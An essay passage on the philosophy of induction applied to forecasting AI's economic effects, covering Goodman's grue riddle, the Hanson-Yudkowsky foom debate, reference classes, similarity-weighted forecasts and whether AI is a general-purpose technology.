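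Another common complaint is that Goodman's theory favours old vocabulary and would have held back science. In the early 1850s, many doctors thought that foul air caused cholera. They had used "foul air" to predict outbreaks for generations, but had hardly ever used "water from below the sewers". According to this complaint, following Goodman's theory would have led them to ignore the water.

Goodman replies that the rule doesn't prohibit new predicates. It rejects a hypothesis with an unfamiliar predicate only when that hypothesis conflicts with one that has a better entrenched predicate and no counterexample. John Snow compared London households that breathed the same air but bought water from different companies, and found far more cholera deaths where the water came from the dirty part of the Thames. The foul-air hypothesis then had a counterexample, so it could no longer override the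 hypothesis that water spread cholera.

This reply works for cholera because the counterexample came in time to be useful. It is less reassuring for AI, because AI itself could be the first counterexample if the job-replacement claim is false. Until that counterexample appeared, anyone following the rule would keep favouring the old category.

Philosophers have more often objected that a history of use is too accidental to justify anything. People might have grown up with other words, and Goodman agreed that our categories began as "chance choices sanctified by habit". He replied that the alternatives depend on habit too. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that "green" differs from "grue" because one picture can represent every green thing, whereas a painter needs two pigments for grue. Goodman answered that one picture would be enough if the painter used black-and-white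 cross-hatching to stand for grue. Anyone who objects that people don't normally paint colours this way is appealing to habit.

Dorst thinks that Goodman could use the same move against almost any other criterion, including Jackson's condition. If so, the other criteria are no better than habit at telling "green" from "grue", but habit could still be a poor guide. This didn't trouble Goodman, because his aim was to describe which inductions people accept. But someone deciding whether to retrain for a new career wants to know which predictions will come true.

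As a test of whether a category has worked, entrenchment's biggest weakness is that it counts uses rather than successes. Astrologers have projected "born under Scorpio" for some two thousand years, and by Goodman's definition all of those projections count, however badly they turned out. His theory rules out the hypotheses that failed, but a new, untested hypothesis about people born under Scorpio would still benefit from the category's long record of use. A forecaster should therefore count only the predictions that people later checked, and note how many came true.

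Even a good record doesn't fully solve the riddle. Dorst constructs a rival to Goodman's rule, under which well-entrenched hypotheses are the right ones to project until some future date and the wrong ones afterwards. Both rules fit every prediction so far, and using entrenchment to choose between them would be circular.

### Hanson's series of growth jumps

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their blogs whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single system would overtake the rest of the world. Their dispute depended largely on whether categories need a record of success in earlier predictions. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson put the chance of such a sudden takeover by a single programmed AI below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

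Hanson expected AI to bring significant change. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* describes history as a few long eras of steady growth separated by abrupt jumps. The table gives the article's figures for the last three eras. The figure for animal brains comes from a later essay in which Yudkowsky quotes Hanson.

| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
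|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | Human population | 250,000 years | about 140 times |
| Farming | Population and output | 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | Output | 15 years | about 60 times |

Hanson wrote that if another jump were as large as the last two, the world economy would take between a week and a month to double. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, which would still be extraordinarily fast.) Hanson thought the most likely cause would be machines that can do most mental work.

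The series also gives a rough date for the next jump. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and, when Hanson wrote, ten in the industrial era, so the jump seemed overdue. But including the era before humans, when brain size doubled sixteen times, delays the predicted jump by decades, to around 2075.

In the article, Hanson calls the earliest transitions very speculative and says it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue. In the debate, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

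Hanson's forecast uses much of the same history as the slow-diffusion claim but groups it differently. Hanson points out that no single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003, and treats inventions such as computers as events within one era. Hanson instead groups industry with farming, and finds that the economy occasionally speeds up by a factor of sixty or more. Hanson and a defender of the slow-diffusion claim could therefore disagree about AI even if they agreed about every date.

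The series has a weakness similar to that of "emeruby", because the quantity that doubles is brain size in one row, the number of people in the next, and economic output in the last. Hanson could reply that population is a fair measure of output when most people live near subsistence. That would connect the last three rows to each other but not to the brain-size row, and without that row the record contains only two jumps.

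### "Test near, apply far"

Yudkowsky called this kind of forecasting "surface" reasoning. Hanson answered that no feature is superficial in itself. A hammer's texture is irrelevant to someone carrying it but important to someone hanging it on a wall. The test of a concept, which Hanson calls an abstraction, is whether it gives insight for the purpose at hand.

Hanson's rule was "test near, apply far", meaning that people should apply to the distant future only concepts that have already proved useful on things they know well. Similarly, if an astronomer explains the empty regions of the distant universe by proposing a new kind of matter, we should ask where we could find or make some nearby, and trust the explanation only after it has passed that test. Hanson thought that the concepts of growth economics pass, since thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, and that Yudkowsky's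 concepts, such as "optimization", had no such history.

This is close to Goodman's theory, but it is better for forecasting because it requires a category to have survived tests, a requirement astrology would fail. It is hard to decide what the economists had tested. They had studied growth rates, diminishing returns and how workers improve with practice. They had not repeatedly predicted jumps between eras, since on Hanson's count only a handful have ever occurred. If entrenchment belongs to classes, the class made up of brains, humans, farming, industry and AI needs its own record of successful predictions, separate from that of the concept of a growth rate.

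Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, arguing that using the word "singularity" for all of these events and for self-improving AI almost settles the argument, because it leads people to expect the same thing from each. Yudkowsky asked where the grouping came from, and contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One person reasons that Socrates resembles other people who drank it and died. Another has never seen anyone drink hemlock, but knows how its poison acts on nerves and muscles. The second person's reason doesn't depend on which group Socrates is put in.

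Hanson replied that people always understand new things using concepts learned from old ones, and that these concepts were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events". That is a fair point about growth economics as a whole, but it doesn't answer the question about the list.

Yudkowsky also argued that the past fits more than one abstraction, using the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Computing power could be growing with time, with the money people invest in chip factories, or with the thinking that human engineers put in. All three descriptions fit the past data because the years, the money and the thinking accumulated together, but they lead to different forecasts if computers start to design the chips and think a thousand times faster than engineers do.

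That example leads to Yudkowsky's main rule, which is to be suspicious when someone extends a pattern past a change in the causes one level below it. Moore's law is a pattern in the output of chip companies, and human engineers are among its causes. In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to extending the curve past the arrival of machines that replace those engineers, but not to extending it to 2015, when the engineers would still be human.

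This is Jackson's condition in another form, with human engineers as the constant feature. An advantage of Yudkowsky's version is that people know to look for such a feature among the causes of the pattern. His version also explains why a short projection can be safe when a longer one from the same data isn't.

### What counts as a tested concept?

Hanson answered that anybody can invent an abstraction that fits the past and predicts something dramatic. He concluded that we need some way to discard most of these abstractions, and that the distant future is the worst place to try out a new one. Yudkowsky admitted that his conclusions were only loose and qualitative, such as that progress should speed up once engineers think a million times faster. Loose predictions are harder to refute, which partly supports Hanson's worry.

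Yudkowsky replied by asking which concepts, testable before human intelligence appeared, would have predicted what humans went on to do. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to predict well. But Yudkowsky had also doubted that an observer at the beginning of life, even one who saw the first self-copying molecule, would have foreseen birds. The example shows that tested concepts can miss the largest changes, but it is no evidence that untested concepts would have predicted them.

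Hanson and Yudkowsky then argued about what "vetted", Hanson's word for a tested concept, means. Hanson had written an economic model of growth with machine workers and offered it as an example of the right approach. Yudkowsky noticed that the model did not separately represent machines that think faster than people, and asked how many new assumptions a person may add to a standard model before it stops being vetted. Yudkowsky wanted Hanson to state the criterion, since otherwise he could apply it only to models whose conclusions seemed wrong.

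Hanson said that confidence in applying a concept should depend on how much people have tested it and how close the new application is to the tested cases, both of which are matters of degree. Economists usually combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and their thinking speed into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves out something important, because a hundred times as many researchers can't do in one year what the original group could do in a hundred years, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month.

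Hanson seems right that testing is a matter of degree, which agrees with Putnam's reading of Goodman. But Yudkowsky's demand was reasonable too. Treating all labour as one quantity may be harmless while everyone thinks at about the same speed, but AI would change that condition. An economist could therefore say the application is near to earlier ones because it uses a standard model, while a critic says it is far from them because the model has never been tested on fast workers. Unless they first say how to measure that distance, each can call the other's concept unvetted.

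Even a tested method can produce a bad forecast. Hanson guessed in 2008, partly by projecting trends, that copies of human brains running on computers would arrive before AI that people program directly. The most capable systems have since come from a third approach, training neural networks on large amounts of data.

### Reference class tennis

In a later essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called it "reference class tennis" when each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. In the exchange he describes, taw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, puts belief in a coming "singularity" in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, with a success rate of 0%. Hanson puts AI in the class of growth jumps. Yudkowsky offers a class of great changes in how the world produces complex things, which includes the origin of life and the start of human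 design. In his view, those earlier changes show that predictions of business as usual end up looking far too cautious.

Each class fits its own past cases, so no side can win the argument by citing them. Yudkowsky adds that how AI turns out won't settle much either. If one AI suddenly overtakes everyone, people will say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled farming. If nothing much happens, they will say the whole thing was like the prophecies in the Book of Daniel.

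Yudkowsky accepts the outside view in some cases. He imagines students who plan to finish their homework about ten days before the deadline and usually finish one day before. When such a student plans to finish the next assignment eight days early, we should predict one day early and ignore the student's explanation of why this time is different. The new assignment resembles the past ones as much as they resemble each other, and the same habits cause the delay each time. Neither is obviously true of farming and AI, so the outside view's success with homework is little reason to trust it there.

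Yudkowsky complained that some people use the phrase "outside view" to end a discussion, as if any further argument were a symptom of bias. Hanson objected to this description, because he had spent a long time answering Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He proposed that they openly compare abstractions by how reliable and how ambiguous each one is, and by how well it has served the people who used it. Yudkowsky had no problem with that. Hanson's proposal is probably the best way out of a dispute over which class to use, because it replaces "my class is the right one" with a claim that someone can check.

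The class of failed prophecies does badly on this check, because its success rate of zero depends on who counts as a prophet. If the class includes people who expected steam engines or computers to transform society, some of them were right. If it includes only religious prophecies, the rate may well be zero, but it is unclear why a forecast about machines belongs there. And if a belief stops being a "prophecy" once it comes true, the class is gerrymandered and its success rate is zero by definition.

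There is still something to learn from failed prophecies. Many sincere and intelligent people have believed that the world was about to change completely, and most of them were wrong, so the sincerity of people who believe it about AI is poor evidence. That is a reason to discount their confidence. It says very little about evidence that doesn't depend on their confidence, such as what the machines can do. (The record of forecasts about AI itself would be a closer comparison.)

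### Old categories and new cases

Dorst's main argument against entrenchment uses a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. In the puzzle, a person has never added numbers as large as 57. "Quus" is defined as an operation that gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both operations, and the puzzle is to explain what makes it true that they meant plus all along.

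Dorst applies the same puzzle to Goodman. Everything people called green in the past was also grue, so their predictions don't settle whether they were projecting the class of green things or the class of grue things. Goodman wanted to use the record of past projections to choose between the two classes, but interpreting that record already requires choosing between them.

Few people seriously wonder whether earlier generations meant grue when they said "green", but the same problem arises with ordinary words for technology. When economists of the last two centuries made predictions about "labour-saving technology", they had in mind looms, tractors and computers, which took over some tasks and left others to people. Their predictions don't settle whether the category includes machines that could do almost all of the tasks, because the economists never had to decide. A forecaster who now puts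 AI in the category is extending it, and its good record with looms doesn't show that the extension is right.

Entrenchment is more useful against new categories. If someone predicts an economic explosion because AI is a "recursive optimizer", or predicts that nothing will happen because AI belongs with "overhyped digital products", we can fairly ask what earlier predictions people made with that category and how many came true. If there are none, the forecaster needs some other argument. The burden of proof is on whoever introduces the category, whether they are an optimist or a pessimist.

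This check also rules out the 2022 rival to the job-replacement claim, because people have never successfully predicted employment by asking whether a machine came into use before 2022.

The new-tasks rival is harder to dismiss. It relies on the idea that employers give work to whoever does it better or more cheaply, which people have used to predict hiring for centuries, though it may look new as a statement about whole technologies. If AI can do the new tasks better and more cheaply than people can, two well-used patterns conflict. A forecaster would predict enough new work from the history of labour-saving technologies, but too little from the history of employers choosing between workers and machines. Neither pattern has a record so much longer that it overrides the other, so a forecaster who relies on one has to explain why AI should behave like that pattern's past cases.

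## Ask what makes the past cases similar to AI

The usual reason given for forecasting AI from past technologies is that AI is similar to them. Some forecasters therefore use every past technology instead of a single reference class, and give the most weight to the ones most like AI. This seems fairer than reference class tennis because nobody has to leave out electricity or the web, but a forecaster still has to decide what makes one technology more like AI than another, and that decision can reverse the forecast.

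### A weighted average of past cases

The economists Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, studied a simple formula for this method. If *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the outcomes of the past cases, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are their similarities to the new case, the forecast is

(*s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

One of their examples is a homeowner who wonders what her house would sell for. No other house is exactly like hers, so she can't look up the answer. But she can learn something from the prices of other houses, and the most similar houses should count most.

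In an invented example, two forecasters use past technologies to predict whether AI will be widely adopted. They code each technology's outcome as 1 if most of the people and firms that could use it did so within twenty years, and 0 otherwise. One forecaster judges similarity to AI by how many parts of the economy use the technology, and the other by whether it reaches people over existing networks.

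| Technology | Outcome | Weight for breadth of use | Weight for delivery over existing networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The web | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Smartphones | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Forecast for AI | | 0.29 | 0.86 |

The first forecaster gets (0.4 + 0.3) / 2.4, or 0.29, and the second gets (0.9 + 0.9) / 2.1, or 0.86. They agree about the history of all four technologies. AI has uses across the economy, as steam and electricity did, and it reaches people over existing networks, as the web did. The forecasters disagree only about which of these similarities matters for how fast a technology spreads.

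A reference class is a special case of this formula, in which every member has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0. A forecaster who gives all four technologies the same weight gets the base rate of 0.5. Weighting lets the forecaster avoid drawing a sharp line between cases that count and cases that don't. But it requires more judgement, because the forecaster has to choose a number for each case instead of a yes or no.

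The formula also can't produce a forecast outside the range of past outcomes. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of five cases in which the outcome rises steadily from 1 to 5. Most people would expect 6 next, but a weighted average of those five numbers can't be higher than 5. Gilboa and colleagues trace this limit to one of the formula's conditions, that if two sets of cases each favour one prediction over another, the two sets combined must also favour it. Trends break this condition because people can see them only by comparing the cases with each other.

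No weighted average of past doubling times could produce Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks, because the shortest doubling time in his series is 15 years. Hanson may be wrong, but a forecaster who uses such an average rules out his forecast before looking at any evidence about AI.

### Why similarity cannot supply the weights

Goodman thought it was a mistake to look to similarity for help. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970; French translation, Goodman 2020), he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and listed seven purposes it cannot serve.

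Similarity to the past can't justify a prediction by itself, since the future is bound to be like the past in some way. Goodman suspected that people often decide which predictions to trust before they decide which cases are similar. For example, if doctors discovered that blood type determined who recovered from a disease, they would start to count patients with the same blood type as similar cases.

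A claim that two things are similar is incomplete until it names the respect in which they are similar, and then the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, "AI is similar to electricity in having uses across the economy" only means that both have uses across the economy. Critics of a forecast can therefore replace each claim of similarity with the property that the two technologies share, and then ask what that property has to do with the outcome.

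Goodman also used the example of luggage at an airport. A pilot cares how much each suitcase weighs, while a passenger cares where it is going and who owns it. So which two suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Similarly, AI might be most like the web when forecasting how soon people will try it, and most like electricity when forecasting how soon it will raise factory output. A forecaster who uses the same similarity score for a past technology in every forecast ignores these differences.

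Counting how many properties two things share can't replace these judgements. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that any two different objects in a finite set share the same number of properties if every possible predicate counts. Suppose the objects are AI, electricity, the web and a banana. A predicate can be true or false of each one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible predicates, if we count predicates that are true of the same objects as one. The predicates that AI and electricity share are true of both, but can be true or false of the web and of the banana, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 of them. AI and the banana also share four, by the same calculation.

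| Predicates shared by AI and electricity are true of | Predicates shared by AI and the banana are true of |
|---|---|
| AI and electricity only | AI and the banana only |
| AI, electricity and the web | AI, the banana and the web |
| AI, electricity and the banana | AI, the banana and electricity |
| all four | all four |

Any two of the four objects share exactly 4 of the 16 predicates. With *n* objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ predicates, so every pair still shares the same number however many objects we add. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

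The obvious reply is that "is AI or a banana" is not a property worth counting. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers it absurd that all pairs of things are equally similar, and argues that similarity depends on shared properties weighted by how natural or important they are. That seems right, but we then need the weights before we can measure similarity, so the weights can't come from similarity. This difficulty is closely related to the one about emeralds, and Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

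Biologists ran into the same problem in practice. *Similarity* (2010), an essay on classification, describes a movement called numerical taxonomy, which grew in the 1960s and 1970s as computers became available. Its members hoped to classify organisms without any theory, by measuring many features and letting an algorithm group the organisms whose measurements were most alike. But when they changed the algorithm's variables, they got different groups. They also had to decide how similar two organisms must be to belong in the same group. Bacteriologists tended to choose 70%, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or 99%. The algorithms are still useful for comparing genes, but they didn't remove the need to choose the variables and the threshold.

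### Estimating the weights from the record

Gilboa and colleagues have a better answer to the question of where the weights come from, which is to estimate them from the past cases. A forecaster scores every technology on several features, such as its cost or how many industries use it. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, then define the similarity between a technology with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and another with scores *x*′₁ to *x*′ₘ as

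*s* = exp(−[*w*₁(*x*₁ − *x*′₁)² + … + *w*ₘ(*x*ₘ − *x*′ₘ)²]).

Each *w* measures how much one feature matters. If the *w* for cost is zero, a difference in cost doesn't affect the similarity, but if it is large, technologies with different costs hardly count as similar.

The forecaster predicts each past technology's outcome from the others and chooses the values of *w* that make the average squared error smallest. (The 2006 version uses the same idea but predicts each case only from earlier ones.) So the two forecasters in the example can check whether breadth or networks would have predicted past outcomes better, rather than argue about which matters more.

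This method works well when there are many cases and few features. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that if the outcome depends smoothly on a fixed set of features, people who use this method will very probably settle on the same features once they have enough varied cases. In their example, anyone can boil water as often as they like, and will find that air pressure matters but the experimenter's name doesn't.

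Argenziano and Gilboa's other example is revolutions. There have been few, nobody can run more as an experiment, and historians can always suggest another feature that might matter. They prove that when the features greatly outnumber the cases, there will very probably be separate sets of features that each fit the record about as well as possible. Two people who have seen the same history can then make different predictions without either having made a mistake.

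Past technologies are much more like revolutions than like boiling water. Suppose that the four technologies in the table also differ in whether firms had to reorganize their work to benefit from them. To keep the example simple, say that firms had to do so for steam and electricity, but not for the web and smartphones. Each of two features now predicts all four outcomes:

- Technologies spread within twenty years if they use existing networks.
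- Technologies spread within twenty years if firms don't have to reorganize.

If AI uses existing networks but also requires firms to reorganize, the first feature gives a forecast close to 1 and the second gives a forecast close to 0. If the forecaster gives both features the same *w*, the forecast is 0.5. The record isn't enough to tell which forecast is right, because none of the four technologies had both features. A technology with both would help, and business software that firms rent over the internet may be an example.

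*On the Definition of Objective Probabilities by Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler 2012) proposes that probabilities calculated with estimated weights should count as objective. This is reasonable for house prices, where buyers and sellers produce thousands of cases. For AI, the proposal could give two objective probabilities, one near 0 and the other near 1.

### Why estimation fails for a constant feature

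More past cases could settle the dispute about networks and reorganization, but not a dispute about a feature that every past technology shares. Suppose every past technology scores 1 for needing people to operate it, and a future AI scores 0. Any two past technologies have the same score, so that feature's term in the formula is zero whatever its *w* is, and every value of *w* fits the record equally well.

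A second, less obvious problem here is that the formula would give the same forecast even if AI were extremely unlike everything in the record. The difference between AI and each past technology is 1, so every similarity shrinks by the same factor. That factor appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels out. For example, if the lack of human operators cuts every weight for breadth of use to a tenth, the forecast is 0.07 / 0.24, which is still 0.29.

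If *w* is infinite, every similarity is zero, and the forecaster has to divide zero by zero. Argenziano and Gilboa fill this gap with an arbitrary default value. (The 2006 version takes a square root inside the formula, so the factor doesn't cancel exactly. A large *w* then pulls the forecast towards the plain base rate. But the record still can't show how large *w* is.)

A forecaster could repair the formula by adding a fallback, the forecast they would make without any history. Suppose the fallback is 0.5, with a weight of 1. With the original weights for breadth, the forecast becomes (0.7 + 0.5) / (2.4 + 1), or 0.35. If the lack of human operators cuts those weights to a tenth, it becomes (0.07 + 0.5) / (0.24 + 1), or 0.46. This is more sensible, because the forecaster now relies less on a less relevant record. But the forecaster had to choose both the fallback and the size of the cut,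 and neither came from the record.

People also tend to ignore a feature that everything in a comparison shares until someone adds an object that lacks it, as the psychologist Amos Tversky found in the 1970s. For example, people who compare European countries with one another don't think about them all being in Europe, but they may do so once someone adds a country from another continent. So a forecaster who has listed how past technologies differ from one another should add AI to the comparison and list the differences again.

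### Natural kinds as a source of the right respects

If neither counting nor estimation can supply the weights, perhaps they should come from real divisions in the world, which some categories seem to pick out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) calls a kind natural if the grouping reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Copper is a standard example. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we can be confident that other pieces will too, because all copper atoms have the same structure, which explains the conduction.

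Jewellers use the word "jade" for two minerals that look alike, jadeite and nephrite. The shared name is useful for selling bracelets, but it can lead to wrong predictions about density. Someone who had weighed only jadeite would expect the next piece of jade to be as dense as the others, but if it were nephrite, it would be lighter for its size.

W. V. Quine used natural kinds to answer Goodman in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). On Quine's view, people can project "green" because green things resemble one another more than grue things do. He also thought people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that evolution explains why it works. An animal that grouped poisonous berries with safe ones would be less likely to have descendants.

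Scientists later replace parts of this inborn sense with a better standard. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo because the two are more closely related. Quine thought that, by this standard, two things are alike if one could take the other's place in the workings of the world as science describes them.

The evolutionary part of this answer doesn't help with technology forecasts, because natural selection didn't favor people who grouped steam engines with power stations. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, also points out that Quine never showed that categories which seem unnatural to people can't be projected.

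Buckner's evidence comes from neural networks that classify pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, but a network labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on altered pictures, and the networks could still classify new, ordinary photographs well. They were using patterns that people can't see but that carry over to new cases, whereas many researchers had thought such networks only picked up accidental quirks of their training pictures. Buckner leaves open whether these patterns are real features of the objects or artefacts of the method. Either way, how strange or natural a category seems to people is weak evidence of whether it is a good one, so the feeling that AI is like electricity is weak evidence for the slow-diffusion claim.

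### Boyd's mechanisms

The second part of Quine's answer, that science improves on our sense of similarity, is more useful. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed it into an account that suits messier subjects than chemistry. He argued that many natural kinds are groups of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together.

Cats, for example, tend to have fur, whiskers and a taste for meat. They share these properties because they inherited them from the same ancestors and keep breeding with one another. No single property is essential, so a hairless cat is still a cat. There may also be borderline cases, which Boyd expected and didn't consider a defect.

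This account can cover things that people make or do, including technologies, which the encyclopedia's definition seems to exclude because they exist only through human interests and actions. Bank runs also exist only through human actions, yet economists can learn about one from another because in each case depositors fear that the bank will run out of money, so each wants to withdraw before the others do. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, takes scientific practice as the guide to which categories are natural kinds, which doesn't exclude economics in advance.

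Boyd's account gives forecasters two better questions than whether AI is similar to electricity. They can ask what mechanism produced the outcome in the past cases, and whether AI has that mechanism. The account also explains why even a good category supports only some predictions. Copper's atomic structure explains why it conducts electricity, but not why a particular bracelet is round, so the bracelet gives us no reason to expect the next copper object to be round.

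### The objection that kinds depend on induction

Critics reply that this is circular. We seem to know that copper is a natural kind because predictions about copper have worked. If we then trust predictions about copper because it is a natural kind, we are only assuming that what worked before will keep working. That assumption doesn't favor "green" over "grue", because predictions using either word have been equally accurate so far.

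Hetzroni, in *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, describes Boyd's account, in which judgements about which categories to project always rest on background theories and on the observations that support those theories. Chemists trust the category "copper" because of their theory of atoms as well as their successful predictions about copper. The theory explains why copper should be uniform in some respects, and it also explains a great deal about other substances.

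Those theories depend on induction too, so Boyd's defence is still partly circular. He accepts this because he thinks we can't justify induction from outside our existing knowledge. Hetzroni notes that some philosophers with otherwise similar views, such as Wesley Salmon and Gerhard Schurz, have criticized circular defences of induction. I don't think Boyd's reply would convince a sceptic like Hume either.

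But a forecaster only needs to know whether one category is better than another. This is a smaller question than Hume's, and background theories can help answer it.

How much a theory helps depends on where its evidence comes from. Experiments on many substances besides copper support the theory of atoms. But a theory of general-purpose technologies may have support only from steam, electricity and computers, the same cases whose pattern the forecaster wants to project. Such a theory adds little to the pattern unless it also has evidence of another sort, such as comparisons between firms that reorganized around computers and firms that only bought them.

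### Is "general-purpose technology" a natural kind?

Of the three claims about AI, the survival claim uses the widest category, "technology", which includes crossbows, penicillin and spreadsheets. People made all of these for some purpose, which may support a few predictions, such as that people will stop using a technology when they find a better one. But it is hard to think of a mechanism that would make all technologies alike in how much they spread, how many jobs they create or how much harm they can do.

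"General-purpose technology" is a better candidate. In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined such technologies by three features: uses in many parts of the economy, a lot of room to improve, and "innovational complementarities". The last means that improving the technology makes it more worthwhile for its users to invent things that go with it, and vice versa. For example, better electric motors gave factory owners more reason to redesign their factories, and redesigned factories gave engineers more reason to improve the motors.

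That feature is the kind of mechanism Boyd had in mind, and it gives a reason to expect delay. The motor maker and the factory owner share the benefits of a better motor or a better factory, so each may invest less than would be best for both and wait for the other to go first. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called the result "too little, too late" innovation.

The need for complementary inventions supports the slow-diffusion claim. The claim isn't true by definition, because economists' definition doesn't include slowness. But the need for these inventions only explains why there would be some delay. Whether the delay lasts three years or forty depends on how long the inventions take, and AI might help to make them.

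Economists also disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. In 2005, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24, starting with the domestication of plants and ending with nanotechnology. Their list includes writing, the railway and ways of organizing work, such as mass production. The domestication of plants took thousands of years to spread, while the internet reached most homes in rich countries within about fifteen years of the first popular web browsers. So a base rate for general-purpose technologies depends heavily on whose list the forecaster uses.

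A long list of cases can also look more unified than it is. In the same paper on similarity, Goodman described three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, writing and the internet both carry information, and the internet and the railway are both networks, but these similarities don't show that writing and the railway should take equally long to change an economy.

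Another problem is that economists usually add a technology to such a list after it has changed the economy. In the 1950s, many people expected nuclear power to transform transport and industry as well as electricity supply, but it was never used that widely. If lists leave out technologies like this, they can't show how often a technology that looks general-purpose early on turns out to be.

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that economic history needs the category of general-purpose technologies. His doubt is reasonable, because a historian can explain why factories were slow to electrify by describing what it cost to rebuild them, without mentioning the category. A forecaster can then ask directly whether firms will face similar costs with AI. The category may still help the forecaster decide which costs to look for, but the forecast is supported by the costs themselves.

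### What would show that AI belongs, and what would follow

By Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition, a general-purpose technology does useful work in many industries, keeps improving, and has innovational complementarities. The first two are fairly easy to check for AI, but the third is harder. If AI has innovational complementarities, firms that redesign their work around it should gain much more than firms that simply buy it, and their new ways of working should lead developers to improve AI further. If firms gain just as much without changing anything, AI lacks the feature that was supposed to cause the delay.

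The comparison also depends on what counts as one technology. AI might be a new general-purpose technology, or it might be a late stage of computing, which has been spreading since the middle of the twentieth century. If it is a late stage, firms may already have made many of the complementary inventions, such as digital records and fast networks. Forecasters need to explain their reasoning if they count AI as new but rely on those earlier inventions to argue that it will spread quickly, or if they count it as old but expect the whole delay to start again.

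Even if AI belongs to the category, this matters for some forecasts much more than for others.

| Outcome | Would membership matter? |
|---|---|
| Delay before productivity rises | Yes, because firms may need time to make complementary inventions |
| Size of the eventual effect on the economy | Yes, because inventions in many industries can add to one another |
| How soon people first try AI | Very little, because someone can try a chatbot without reorganizing anything |
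| Enough new work | Only in part, because complementary inventions create tasks but people might not be the ones who do them |
| Civilization continues | No, because the mechanism has nothing to do with how much harm a technology can cause |

A forecaster could therefore be right that AI is a general-purpose technology and still be wrong to project the past record on jobs onto it. The mechanism might operate in only some industries. A hospital may have to change its rules, training and records before AI makes it more productive, while a translation agency may only have to change its software. Electricity might be the better guide for the hospital, and the web for the agency.

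## Find the facts that would carry the pattern over to AI

Someone has to study hospitals to find out whether they must change their records before AI helps them. A general principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones would save much of this work, because it would apply to hospitals, translation agencies and everything else at once. Philosophers after Hume looked for such a principle, and the way they failed explains why a forecaster needs particular facts instead.

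### Mill's principle

The best-known attempt is in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill held that the course of nature is uniform, so that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases "of a certain description". He added that "the only difficulty is, to find what description", which is the same difficulty that Goodman's riddle poses.

Norton (2018), in *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, agrees with the philosopher Wesley Salmon that every version of the principle is "either too strong to be true or else too weak to be useful". Read strictly, it is false because most things differ from place to place and from year to year. Computers became vastly cheaper over the last fifty years, for example, while haircuts did not. Read loosely, the principle is only that *some* things stay the same, without specifying which, so people with opposite forecasts can both appeal to it. One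 person can hold that AI will take decades to spread because technologies take a uniform time to spread, and another that it will take three years because each technology has spread faster than the last and *that* trend is uniform.

Bertrand Russell tried to be more specific. In 1948 he proposed five postulates for induction, one of which denies that a cause can act on a distant thing with nothing in between. But Norton (2003) points out in *A Material Theory of Induction* that if induction depended on this postulate, it would be impossible in any universe where causes act at a distance. That is hard to believe, since people there could presumably still learn which berries were poisonous.

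Mill thought that the principle came from experience. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science*, he held that people first make many particular generalizations, which together support the conclusion that every kind of event has sufficient conditions that people can discover. An investigator can then list the possible causes of an event and eliminate them by comparing cases, which is still a good method. If electric motors raised output only in factories that changed their layout, the motors alone did not cause the rise. But knowing that an event has *some* cause doesn't help the investigator list the possible ones. Comparing past technologies also can't eliminate a feature they all share.

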